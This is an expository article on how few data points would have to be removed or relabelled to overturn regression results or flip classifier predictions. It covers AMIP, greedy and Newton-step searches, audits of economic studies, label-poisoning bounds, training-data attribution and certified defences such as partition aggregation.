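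When the assumptions roughly hold, the theory seems to describe real data well. Azar and colleagues tested it on a standard data set of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features and a measure of how far the disease had progressed after a year. The features and outcomes had light tails, although some features were moderately correlated. They removed up to 44 patients, each time deleting the most influential one remaining, and recorded how the coefficient for body mass index changed. The change grew roughly in proportion to (k/n)·log(en/k), where k is the number of patients removed and n is the original number. They chose the constant of proportionality, 60, to make the predicted curve match the measured one, so the comparison supports the predicted shape of the growth but not its size.

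## Searching for the observations that overturn a fitted result

The least-squares theorems leave their constants unspecified, so an analyst can't use them to work out how many records would have to be removed to overturn a particular result. The direct way to find out is to remove some records, refit the model and look at the new result, but choosing which records to remove is difficult.

Testing every combination of records is impractical even for small data sets. At one second per refit, testing all 166,167,000 sets of three in a data set of 1,000 records would take more than five years, and testing all sets of four would take about 1,300 years. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) estimate that testing every set of 16 in a study of 16,500 households would take over 10^46 years. Practical methods therefore estimate each record's effect from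 a single fit and use the estimates to decide which records to remove.

### The effect of one record

Give each record i a weight w_i, which is 1 if the record is in the data and 0 if it is not. Many models choose their parameters θ by solving an equation of the form

Σ_i w_i·G(θ, d_i) = 0,

where d_i is the record and G is its pull on the parameters. At the fitted value θ̂, the pulls of all the records cancel out. Least squares works this way, and so does logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome. For a straight line through the origin with slope θ, the pull of a record is x_i(y_i − θx_i).

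If record i loses a little weight, the pulls no longer cancel, and the parameters have to move until they do. Broderick and colleagues calculate this movement by differentiating the equation with respect to w_i:

G(θ̂, d_i) + [Σ_j ∂G(θ̂, d_j)/∂θ]·∂θ̂/∂w_i = 0.

Solving for the last factor gives

∂θ̂/∂w_i = −[Σ_j ∂G(θ̂, d_j)/∂θ]^(−1)·G(θ̂, d_i).

For the line through the origin, the sum in brackets is −Σ_j x_j², so the influence of record i on the slope is

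ψ_i = x_i·e_i / Σ_j x_j²,

where e_i = y_i − θ̂x_i is the residual, the amount by which the line misses the record. A record has a large influence only if it combines an extreme feature with a large residual. Removing it takes its weight from 1 to 0, which changes the slope by roughly −ψ_i. This is Hampel's influence function, evaluated at the data in hand and divided by the number of records. The chain rule extends it to anything that depends smoothly on the parameters, including one patient's score.

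### From one record to many

Broderick and colleagues build a search on these influences, which they call the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, or AMIP. It has five steps:

1. Fit the model once and decide what change would reverse the conclusion, such as a positive slope becoming negative.
2. Compute the influence of every record on that result.
3. Sort the records by influence.
4. Add up the influences, starting with the largest, until the total exceeds the change needed.
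5. Remove those records, refit the model and check whether the conclusion has really changed.

The first four steps take one fit, n quick calculations and a sort. An analyst who cares about statistical significance can apply the same steps to the end of the confidence interval nearest zero. For a positive estimate, that end is the estimate minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose a regression has six patients, where x is how far a patient's drug dose was above or below the usual one, and y is how much better or worse the patient did than expected. The products xy add up to 8 and the squares x² to 20, so the slope of the line through the origin is 8/20 = 0.4, which suggests that higher doses help.

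| Patient | x | y | Residual | Influence | Exact fall in slope if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| E | −1 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| F | −2 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.28 | −0.35 |

The slope must fall by more than 0.4 to become negative. Patient A's influence is 3 × 1.8/20 = 0.27, which is too small alone, but A and B have a combined influence of 0.49. AMIP therefore removes both and predicts a slope of −0.09. For the other four patients, the products add up to −7 and the squares to 7, so the refitted slope is −1. The sign changes as predicted, but the slope falls by 1.4, nearly three times the predicted amount.

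Removing A alone would have been enough, because without A the products add up to −1 and the squares to 11, which gives a slope of −1/11. The influence calculation did not show this because it keeps the sum of squares at 20, although A contributes 9 of that. For a single removal, the exact change is ψ_i/(1 − h_i), where h_i = x_i²/Σ_j x_j² is the record's share of the sum of squares, called its leverage. A's leverage is 0.45, so removing it changes the slope by almost twice its influence.

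In a data set of thousands of records with no extreme features, every leverage is tiny and the two columns nearly agree. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 such records and found the approximation very good when they removed less than 2.5% of them. They also prove that when they remove a small fraction α of the records, the approximation error is at most a constant times α, and the change itself is at most a constant times √α. They don't expect the constants to be useful in practice, which is one reason for the refit.

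No matter how the records were chosen, the refit proves that the slope can change sign. Removing A and B reverses it, so at most two deletions are needed, and the exact column shows that one is enough. But this kind of search covers only records that may not belong in the data, not mistyped values or patients missing from the table. If A is a real patient whose outcome someone mistyped, correcting the 3 to any value below 1/3 would also reverse the slope.

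### Published results that a few records reverse

Broderick and colleagues applied AMIP to several well-known economic studies, including one of Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the state's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Researchers surveyed winners and losers a year later. Winning improved all seven self-reported health measures, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. For six of the seven, removing less than 1% of the sample reversed the sign of the effect.

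The second study concerned Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households in some villages. The original researchers found that consumption rose among these households and among their non-poor neighbours, who received nothing. The effect on the poor households was hard to overturn, but the effect on their neighbours was easy to overturn. The audit also covered seven randomised trials of microcredit, which offered small loans to households and measured the effect on business profits. None of these trials had found a statistically significant effect on profit, so the last column of the table counts removals that make a result gain significance as well as those that make it lose significance.

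| Study and outcome | Records | Removed to reverse the sign | Removed to change significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon lottery, health not poor | about 23,000 | 156 (0.67%) | 101 (0.43%) |
| Oregon lottery, days without impairment | about 22,000 | 74 (0.34%) | 11 (0.05%) |
| Progresa, poor households, last period | about 10,500 | 697 (6.63%) | 435 (4.14%) |
| Progresa, non-poor households, last period | about 4,300 | 30 (0.70%) | 3 (0.07%) |
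| Microcredit, Mexico | 16,561 | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) |
| Microcredit, Mongolia | about 960 | 16 (1.66%) | 2 (0.21%) |

Refitting confirmed every reversal in the table. In a few other cases, AMIP predicted a significant estimate of the opposite sign, but the refitted estimate changed sign without reaching significance.

The result of the largest microcredit trial was the easiest to overturn. Among its 16,561 Mexican households, access to credit appeared to reduce profit by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. One household had an influence of 4.95, meaning that removing it was predicted to raise the estimate by $4.95. Removing it did raise the estimate to +$0.40, as predicted. Without the 15 most influential households, the estimate was +$7.03 and statistically significant.

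Broderick and colleagues also audited a more elaborate Bayesian model that pooled all seven trials and allowed for extreme profits. Removing 74 of roughly 35,000 households still reversed the sign of the estimated average effect on the size of positive profits.

Whether these numbers are surprisingly small depends on how large each original effect was. Broderick and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio gives a rough benchmark. If the influences follow a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1% of records moves the result by 0.0266 times the noise. The shift reaches its upper limit of about 0.1 times the noise only if all the removed records have the same influence.

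The Oregon measure that was hardest to overturn was whether people rated their health as good or better. The estimate was 0.039 with a standard error of 0.008, and about 23,400 people answered, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.032. If influences were normally distributed, reversing the sign would require removing about 1.2% of the records. With AMIP, it took 286 removals, or 1.22%, so the result is about as fragile as expected for an effect of this size with normally distributed influences.

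For Mexico, the ratio is only 0.006, but the same calculation gives about 30 households, and removing just one was enough to reverse the result. That household accounts for about 70% of the squared standard error, so removing it lowered the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19. The Oregon result is easy to reverse because the effect is small compared with the variation between people, whereas the Mexican result depends mostly on one extreme record. An analyst would want to examine that record before deciding what the trial shows.

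Non-significant results are fragile for another reason. Broderick and colleagues point out that, in a large enough sample, removing any fixed fraction of the records can make such a result significant, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows but the change in the estimate caused by the removal does not. It is therefore less remarkable that removing 14 records made the Mexico result significant than that removing one reversed its sign.

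### Heavy tails, related records and the Huber loss

Azar and colleagues reanalysed the Progresa data to explain why the results seemed to contradict the least-squares theorems. In the last period, non-poor households consumed 217 pesos on average, with a standard deviation of 267. Reversing the sign of the estimate required removing 26 households, which consumed 2,154 pesos on average. The highest consumption among them was 7,470 pesos, about 27 standard deviations above the mean for non-poor households. The theorems assume light tails, so they don't guarantee that this estimate is robust.

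In the original audit, Broderick and colleagues argued that trimming outliers need not make a result robust. Their example was Progresa, where results remained fragile even though the researchers had already excluded non-poor households with consumption above 10,000 pesos. This supports the claim for that trimming rule, but the rule left in households at ten or twenty times the standard deviation, so the example doesn't show that the remaining fragility is unrelated to outliers.

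Azar and colleagues then replaced least squares with a regression that uses the Huber loss. Least squares penalises the square of each residual, so a record's pull keeps growing with its distance from the line. The Huber loss is also quadratic for small residuals, but it becomes linear beyond a cut-off τ, which limits the pull to that of a residual of size τ. They searched for damaging removals under both methods:

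| Households and period | Records | Least squares: estimate | Removed to reverse it | Huber: estimate | Removed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, first | 10,781 | 16.53 | 224 | 14.16 | 570 |
| Non-poor, first | 4,543 | −5.53 | 5 | −0.52 | 5 |
| Poor, second | 9,489 | 28.65 | 314 | 22.13 | 817 |
| Non-poor, second | 3,769 | 23.19 | 21 | 11.21 | 124 |
| Poor, last | 10,368 | 32.52 | 555 | 26.00 | 1,145 |
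| Non-poor, last | 4,191 | 21.12 | 26 | 13.42 | 162 |

Reversing the Huber estimate took two to six times as many removals as reversing the original, except for non-poor households in the first period, where the original estimate was not significant. The signs of the estimates also agree, and Azar and colleagues consider the original findings largely reaffirmed. That seems fair for poor households, but the estimated effect for non-poor households in the second period fell from 23 pesos to 11.

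The two methods may also estimate different quantities. Azar and colleagues set the cut-off τ to 1. If they applied this to consumption in pesos, as their formula suggests, nearly every household's residual exceeded the cut-off, and the regression was close to a median regression. A government that wants to know how much total consumption rises needs the mean, which should include households with very high consumption if their figures are correct. If those figures are typing errors, their influence should be limited. Someone has to check the records, because neither the audit nor the Huber loss can distinguish correct figures from errors.

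The Nightlights study, published by Luis Martinez in 2022, is fragile for a different reason. Martinez compared official economic growth with the growth of night-time light seen from satellites, and estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35%. His data had 3,895 records, each covering one of 184 countries in one year between 1992 and 2013. Removing 110 of them, less than 3%, reverses the sign of the relevant coefficient. Azar and colleagues attribute this to correlation between records, because the 110 are concentrated in a few countries and in the earliest and latest years. With the Huber loss, the number of removals needed to reverse the sign rose to 170, about 4.4% of the records.

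This reanalysis is a good argument against concluding that least squares is fragile in general. The audits' findings still hold, since the published estimates do reverse when those households or country-years are removed. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the Oregon results, where each outcome is either a yes-or-no answer or a number of days out of 30. No such outcome can be extreme, yet removing around half a percent of the records was often enough to overturn a result. Azar and colleagues report that in simulations with light-tailed data, the Huber estimate depended on the number of removals in the same way as the least-squares estimate. A robust loss protects against extreme outcomes but does little to stabilize an effect that is small compared with ordinary variation.

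### When the effects do not add up

AMIP assumes the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' separate effects. This fails when records hide each other's influence, which statisticians call masking. Suppose most records in a data set follow a line through the origin with slope −1, and their x² values sum to 10 and their xy values to −10. Two more records lie far away, both at (10, 10). The fitted slope for all the data is 190/210, or about 0.90.

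Removing one of the distant records gives a slope of 90/110, or 0.82. The slope hardly changes because the other distant record holds the line in place. Removing both gives a slope of −1. The separate effects add up to about 0.17, but removing both records together changes the slope by 1.90. Computing each separate effect exactly would not fix this error, because it comes from adding the effects.

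A greedy search can often avoid this problem. It removes the most damaging record, refits the model, recomputes the effect of every remaining record, and repeats. Once one of the distant records is gone, the large effect of the other becomes visible.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on data sets in which removing about 1% or less of the records reverses the sign of a least-squares coefficient. They counted a method as failing if the coefficient kept its sign after they removed the records the method selected and refitted the model. The table covers five methods: AMIP; the sum of exact single-record effects; two greedy searches, one based on influences and the other on exact effects; and NetApprox, which treats the search as a series of optimisation problems.

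| Data | Removed | Coefficient before and after | AMIP | Exact sum | Greedy AMIP | Greedy exact | NetApprox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1 → about −1 | fails | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Two groups with the same trend | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 → −0.99 | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Most records with nearly equal x | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40 → −1.04 | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
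| Gene activity in mouse brain cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 → −0.003 | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | 207.78 → −6.66 | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Body measurements of sparrows | 1 of about 130 | −0.69 → 0.40 | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

The first three data sets are synthetic and the others are real, although the researchers reduced the house and sparrow data so that one to three records would make up about 1% of each set. Only the greedy search with exact effects passed every test.

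The single outlier, at x = y = 1,000,000, is an extreme case of the leverage problem from the six-patient example. It pulls the line almost exactly through itself, so its residual is close to zero. Influence depends on the residual, so AMIP ranks the outlier below ordinary records. The exact formula divides by 1 − h, which is also nearly zero for this record, and so recovers its large effect. The outlier is obvious in a plot, and Huang and colleagues recommend plotting the data alongside any automated search.

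Linear approximations can also fail when a parameter is near the limit of its possible values. In the Bayesian microcredit model, Broderick and colleagues tried to reduce the estimated spread of the effect between countries, which can't be negative. According to the approximation, removing 177 households should have lowered the logarithm of the spread from −2.3 to −4.1, but it rose to −0.2 when they refitted the model.

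### Newton steps

The six-patient example also suggests a better approximation for removing a group. The influence method divides the total pull of A and B, 3 × 1.8 + 2 × 2.2 = 9.8, by the sum of squares for all six patients, and so predicts that the slope will fall by 9.8/20 = 0.49. Dividing instead by the sum of squares for the four remaining patients gives 9.8/7 = 1.4, which is the exact fall, from 0.4 to −1.

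This is a single step of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by successive approximation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, write the two estimates for the removal of a set T as

influence: θ̂ + H^(−1)·Σ_{i∈T} g_i

Newton step: θ̂ + H_{−T}^(−1)·Σ_{i∈T} g_i

where g_i is the gradient of record i's loss at θ̂. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and H_{−T} is the same matrix without the removed records. For least squares the Newton step is exact for a set of any size, provided that the remaining records still determine the coefficients.

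For logistic regression, the Newton step is an approximation. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove bounds on its error when the features are normally distributed and the number of removals k and the number of features d are much smaller than √n. For the worst set of k records, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is of order (k² + kd)/n². The distance between the Newton and influence estimates is of order (k² + √k·d^(3/2))/n².

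With 400 features and 4 removals, the numerators are about 1,600 for the Newton step and 16,000 for the influence estimate. Constants aside, the influence estimate is then about ten times as far from the refitted model as the Newton step is. With 4 features and 400 removals, both numerators are about 160,000, so the theorem shows no clear advantage for the Newton step on the worst set. For randomly chosen sets of 400, the Newton step is still about ten times as accurate. Earlier experiments had suggested that influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing records, especially in models with many features.

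These results assume normally distributed features, which rules out the distant clusters that caused most of the failures in Huang and colleagues' tests. The Newton step is also harder to use in a search because it requires a new matrix for every candidate set, whereas influences can be sorted and added. It is therefore mainly useful for checking a set that another method has suggested, or for updating a greedy search one record at a time.

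### The cost of searching larger data sets

Huang and colleagues timed the methods on a laptop-class processor with 75,000 simulated records and 50 features. AMIP took 0.03 seconds, the greedy search with exact effects took 76 seconds, and NetApprox took about an hour.

AMIP's speed advantage over the greedy search grows with the size of the data set. If the fraction of records removed stays the same, AMIP's running time is roughly proportional to the number of records, n, while the greedy search takes time proportional to n² because it has more records to remove and more candidates to consider at every step. By this scaling, a million records would take AMIP about 0.4 seconds and the greedy search almost four hours.

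For least squares, a shortcut gives the exact effect of removing any one record without refitting. Models without such a shortcut require much more computation. Removing 1% of 75,000 records one at a time, and refitting for every candidate at every step, would take about 56 million refits. Greedy AMIP refits once per removal, so it would need only 750, but it failed the test with the single outlier. Even 750 refits may be too many for a model that takes hours to train.

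### What a failed search leaves open

The number of removals a search finds is an upper limit on the smallest number that would overturn the result. Martinez audited his own Nightlights result with AMIP and found 136 records whose removal reversed it, and a later greedy search needed only 110. For the poor households in the last Progresa period, AMIP needed 697 removals and the greedy search 555, although the two teams had cleaned the data slightly differently. Nobody has shown that 110 or 555 is the minimum.

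A result is not necessarily robust because AMIP found no damaging set. Sometimes all the influences that push toward a reversal add up to less than the change needed, and AMIP reports that no removal could reverse the result. Broderick and colleagues warn against taking this literally, since removing enough records will change almost any estimate. They interpret it as meaning that removing a small fraction of the records would not reverse the result, but in some of the tests by Huang and colleagues, even this weaker reading is wrong.

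The greedy search has usually worked well, but it can also fail. Other researchers have constructed data sets on which it fails, and Huang and colleagues built similar ones, though they found no realistic example in which the version with exact effects failed. Their tests on real data could not have uncovered a set of records that every method misses, because they knew a result was fragile only when at least one method reversed it. Their synthetic data avoid this problem because they planted the damaging records themselves, but those records formed obvious outliers or clusters.

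## Searching for the training points that flip one prediction

A regression coefficient describes a whole population, but a patient or a loan applicant is affected by a single prediction, which may depend on training records that matter little to anyone else's. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest group of training records whose removal would change a model's decision for a given case. For deletions, the size of this minimal flipping set is the robustness radius plus one.

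### The one-pass and iterative searches

The simpler of their two algorithms closely resembles AMIP, although they developed it independently. It ranks and adds up influences as AMIP does, but uses influences on the predicted probability for one case, and stops when the total crosses the decision threshold. If the total never crosses it, the search ends without finding a set.

The iterative algorithm tries to shrink the group that the first pass returns. It shifts the model's parameters to approximate a fit without the group, re-estimates each member's influence at those parameters, and looks for a smaller group among them that would be enough to flip the prediction. It repeats this until the group stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

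The iterative search can miss the true minimum because a record that the first pass leaves out can never return. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a similar problem for searches that build a group one record at a time. If none of the best groups of a given size contains an early choice, the search cannot reach any of them. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves, however, that in linear regression, under certain conditions, refitting after each removal finds the best pair even when the two records' effects partly cancel.

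Yang, Jain and Wallace tested their algorithms on five collections of text. The tasks were to predict whether a film review or a tweet was positive, whether an essay's score was in the top 10% (an "A"), whether a text expressed joy or sadness, and whether a post was hate speech. All the models were logistic regressions with a penalty on large coefficients. Their features were either word counts or numerical summaries of the text from BERT, a language model. The percentages below are shares of all test cases, and a flip counts as confirmed if the prediction changed after retraining without the set.

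| Data (training records) | Features | Set found | One-pass: average size | One-pass: flip confirmed | Iterative: average size | Iterative: flip confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (6,920) | words | 78% | 247 | 78% | 151 | 78% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 79% | 484 | 76% | 303 | 72% |
| Essays (11,678) | words | 12% | 352 | 12% | 134 | 11% |
| Essays | BERT | 9% | 484 | 9% | 135 | 8% |
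| Emotions (9,025) | words | 91% | 500 | 91% | 345 | 91% |
| Emotions | BERT | 83% | 524 | 78% | 327 | 71% |
| Hate speech (9,632) | words | 67% | 808 | 65% | 415 | 60% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 53% | 546 | 49% | 239 | 44% |
| Tweets (18,000) | words | 99% | 345 | 98% | 177 | 91% |
| Tweets | BERT | 90% | 858 | 73% | 569 | 68% |

The iterative sets averaged between 1% and 4.4% of the training data, and in many cases a few dozen records were enough. These averages leave out the cases where the search found no set, which probably include the most robust predictions. The smaller sets failed somewhat more often to flip the prediction when the model was retrained. The iterative search took at most about two seconds per case, and a single pass took a fraction of a second.

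The search failed for about nine essays in ten, although flipping sets almost certainly exist for most of them. About 10,500 of the training essays scored below an A, and a model trained without them, on A essays alone, would almost always predict an A.

### A confident prediction that rests on ten records

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, including 10 patients with a rare metabolic disorder, of whom 9 deteriorated. Among the other patients, 20% deteriorated. A logistic regression with one feature z, which is 1 for patients with the disorder and 0 for everyone else, estimates the risk as

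p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bz))).

Without a penalty, the fitted model predicts a risk for each group equal to the share of that group that deteriorated. This gives a = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and a + b = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the predicted risk for a new patient with the disorder is 0.9. The model would predict the same risk if 1,000 patients had the disorder and 900 of them deteriorated.

| Patients with the disorder | Predicted risk | Relabellings that bring it below 0.5 | Removals that bring it below 0.5 |
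|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 401 | 801 |

The predicted risk depends on the share of similar patients who deteriorated, while the size of the flipping set also depends on how many similar patients there were. If the hospital collects a million records and the disorder stays equally rare, the second row applies, and the number of wrong labels the prediction can withstand grows roughly in proportion to the data. If the extra records come from clinics with no cases of the disorder, five wrong labels are still enough to flip the prediction.

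A penalty on large coefficients makes the model less confident about small groups. With a common setting (half the squared coefficient b added to the total loss), the risk for the group of 10 falls to about 0.68, and relabelling three points flips the prediction. The risk for the group of 1,000 stays at about 0.90.

In the text data, Yang, Jain and Wallace found that the further a predicted probability was from 0.5, the more training points tended to have to be removed to flip the prediction. A probability near 0.5 is therefore a useful warning that a prediction may depend on only a few points. But there were many exceptions, in which the model was moderately or highly confident and removing a fairly small set would still have changed its decision.

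The hospital example also shows why the one-pass search can miss a small set. The influence function estimates that removing one of the nine deteriorated patients lowers the risk by (1 − 0.9)/10 = 0.01. The estimated risk after removing all nine is therefore 0.81, and the search reports failure. The refitted risk is zero, because the only remaining patient with the disorder did not deteriorate. In this model without a penalty, if the original predicted risk is p, the estimate after removing every deteriorated patient in the group is p², so the search succeeds only if p is below about 0.71. Models with overlapping features don't follow this exact rule, but the same underestimation may explain many of the failed searches.

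### Relabelling instead of removing

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, adapted the one-pass search to wrong labels. In logistic regression, a record with features x and label y (0 or 1) contributes (y − p)x to the gradient used to fit the coefficients, where p is the model's predicted probability that y is 1. Deleting the record removes this contribution. Relabelling it changes y by 1, which adds or subtracts x.

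If the model gives a record's label a probability of 0.9, relabelling the record has an estimated effect ten times that of removing it. The two effects are nearly equal only for records that the model fits very badly. In the hospital example, each relabelling lowers the risk by 0.1, exactly as estimated.

The average set sizes on uncorrupted training data show the same advantage:

| Method | Loans | Film reviews | Hate speech |
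|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, one-pass | 965 | 713 | 769 |
| Removal, iterative | 440 | 637 | 412 |
| Relabelling, one-pass | 67 | 139 | 49 |

The relabelling search found a set of training records for at least 99% of the film reviews, tweets and hate-speech cases, about 76% of the essays and 61% of the loans. Retraining confirmed a flip for 87% of the hate-speech cases with word counts, but only 39% of the essays with BERT features. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training records can always flip a prediction. The small average set sizes may therefore be too low for some predictions.

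Yang, Xu and Yu also deliberately mislabeled some of the training data. As the share of wrong labels rose from zero to half, the flipping sets became smaller. Accuracy hardly changed until about 30% of the labels were wrong, so a model's predictions can become easier to flip with little loss of accuracy.

For certain support vector machines, another kind of classifier, the labels' contributions to a score add up exactly. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that, for these models, flipping the labels with the largest contributions first gives the smallest number of flips that changes the prediction.

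### Upper and lower bounds for linear classifiers

The relabelling search requires knowledge of how the model was trained. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, assume that an attacker knows only that the model is a linear classifier, which separates the two classes with a straight boundary. They define robustness as the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change for some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the target case the desired label. This equals the smallest number of training records that a linear classifier can misclassify while giving the target case that label.

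They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly on every data set. They therefore compute a range for the number.

The lower bound comes from splitting the training data into parts and using integer programming to find the fewest errors a classifier can make on each part. The sum of these minimums is a lower bound because a classifier for the whole data set cannot make fewer errors on any part than the best classifier for that part. The bound is often weak because each part can have a different best classifier. If a part has fewer records than features, a linear classifier can usually fit all its labels, so the part adds nothing to the total.

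To find an upper bound on the number of label changes needed to flip a prediction, the method adds copies of the target case with the desired label to the training data (one more copy than there are records) and trains a classifier. If the classifier gives the case the desired label, the number of original records it misclassifies is an upper bound. The method repeats this for ten classifiers and keeps the lowest count. In one example, changing two of 1,404 labels was enough to make a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

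Gupta and colleagues tested 15 data sets, including these seven. The bounds are averages over test cases. The second-to-last column gives the share of cases that got the desired label after the model was retrained with the label changes behind the upper bound. The last column gives the share for which the earlier relabelling search found any set of training points to relabel.

| Data | Records | Features | Lower bound | Upper bound | Desired label after retraining | Earlier search found a set |
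|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% | 8% |
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 16 | 0.68 | 38 | 55% | 66% |
| Film reviews, words | 6,920 | 300 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% | 100% |
| Essays, BERT | 11,678 | 768 | 0 | 351 | 22% | 76% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 18 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% | 60% |
| Tweets, words | 18,000 | 300 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% | 99% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 41 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% | 19% |

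The average upper bound is at least 29 times the lower bound in every row, so the range gives little information about a typical case. It can be more informative for individual cases. In the census data, the median lower bound was zero, but 5% of cases had a lower bound above 500.

The earlier search found a set for every test case in only 2 of the 15 data sets, while the new method always gave an upper bound. But the new method's advantage is smaller than that difference, because changing the labels usually did not produce the desired prediction for the digits and the census data, where the earlier search failed most often. This can happen because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the training program may choose a different one.

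The definition also counts records that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway. In the 2023 removal experiments, a logistic regression on word counts was only 70% accurate on the tweet task, so many of the 4,256 "label changes" are probably ordinary errors of fit. Flipping a trained model's prediction doesn't require changing those labels, and the sets from the earlier search averaged only 216 records. The lower bound is therefore not a guarantee for a trained model. A prediction close to the threshold might flip after one relabelling even if its lower bound is in the hundreds.

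### Contesting a decision through its training data

Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that people could use a flipping set to contest a decision about them. In one of their examples, a model predicted that an essay about a brave cyclist would score below an A, although its actual score was an A. Removing a single training essay would have reversed the prediction. That training essay had scored below an A and discussed the mood of a memoir, so the student could argue that it was irrelevant to their own.

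They acknowledge the difficulty that a prediction may have several flipping sets. In the hospital example, any five of the nine deteriorated patients form a minimal relabelling set, which gives 126 different sets. If a clerk checks one set and finds all five labels correct, some of the other four may still be wrong. Checking all nine labels would settle whether label errors in this group could have determined the prediction. If training uses random numbers, the set may also change with the seed.

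A record in a flipping set isn't necessarily wrong. Yang, Xu and Yu planted wrong labels in 30% of the training records and computed relabelling sets for cases that the model misclassified. In the hate-speech data, about 87% of the records in these sets had planted errors. In the loan data, only about 34% did, which is hardly better than choosing records at random.

Removing a set of training points can flip correct predictions too. When tweets were represented by word counts, the iterative removal search flipped 91% of all predictions, including many that were right. Finding such a set therefore doesn't justify overturning a decision unless someone can show that the training points in that set are wrong or irrelevant.

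A pattern across many decisions may be better evidence. In another experiment, Yang, Xu and Yu gave 40% of loan applicants an arbitrary "tag X" and the rest a "tag Y", then relabelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. For misclassified applicants with tag X, 60% of the records in the flipping sets came from the corrupted group, compared with 23% for those with tag Y. Such a difference would give an auditor good reason to check how the lender had labelled applicants with tag X.

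### Predicting the effect of removals in deep networks

The models in these experiments were mostly logistic regressions with a single best fit. A deep neural network can end up with many different sets of parameters, depending on its starting point and the order of its training data, which makes the usual influence formula unreliable. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates the influence of each training example by working backwards through the training run. It computes how the example's weight at each step affected the final result, then adds up these contributions. The method fixes all random choices, so its estimates apply to one particular model.

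They tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training examples, retraining the model, and comparing its actual loss on a test case with the loss the method had predicted. Over many removals, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.96 for the image classifier ResNet-9 and 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma.

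In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 for MAGIC on the same image task when they removed 1% of the examples and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the correlation was above 0.99 at both percentages. The language-model results cover only the fine-tuning examples, not errors in the much larger body of text from which the models first learned.

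MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it needs a separate calculation for each test case. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by measuring combinations of cases and estimating the individual influences from them. When they used 100 calculations for 500 cases and removed 1% of the training examples, the correlation fell to 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model. Checking one important prediction may therefore be practical, but checking every prediction with the same accuracy still takes a lot of computation.

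These correlations are for random groups, whereas a flipping set contains the examples that shift the prediction most in one direction. If the influences of 50,000 training examples follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the effects of 500 random examples mostly cancel, while the 500 with the largest influence in one direction have a combined estimated effect about 60 times as large as the typical random total. A linear estimate that works for small changes may fail for one of this size. Anyone who uses MAGIC to propose a flipping set should therefore retrain the network once without those examples to check that the prediction really changes.

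## Proofs that no small set of errors can change a prediction

A search can only put an upper limit on a prediction's robustness radius. A lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that corrupting up to a stated number of observations cannot change the prediction.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes methods of this kind with two standard terms, "sound" and "complete". A method is sound if every prediction it certifies as robust is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust prediction. Retraining the model on every allowed data set would be sound and complete, but it is feasible only for tiny problems. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so a prediction they fail to certify may still be robust.

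### Voting over separate parts of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, trains models on separate parts of the data and predicts by majority vote, like the simple defence described earlier with the lethal dose conjecture. Suppose a hospital divides 10,000 records into 50 parts of about 200 each. For a new patient, 33 models predict high risk and 17 predict low risk. An inserted or deleted record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Seven errors can reduce the majority to 26 against 24, and eight can produce a tie. The prediction therefore survives any seven insertions or deletions, or any eight if a tie keeps the current class.

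In general, if the leading class has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, the prediction survives k insertions or deletions whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1,

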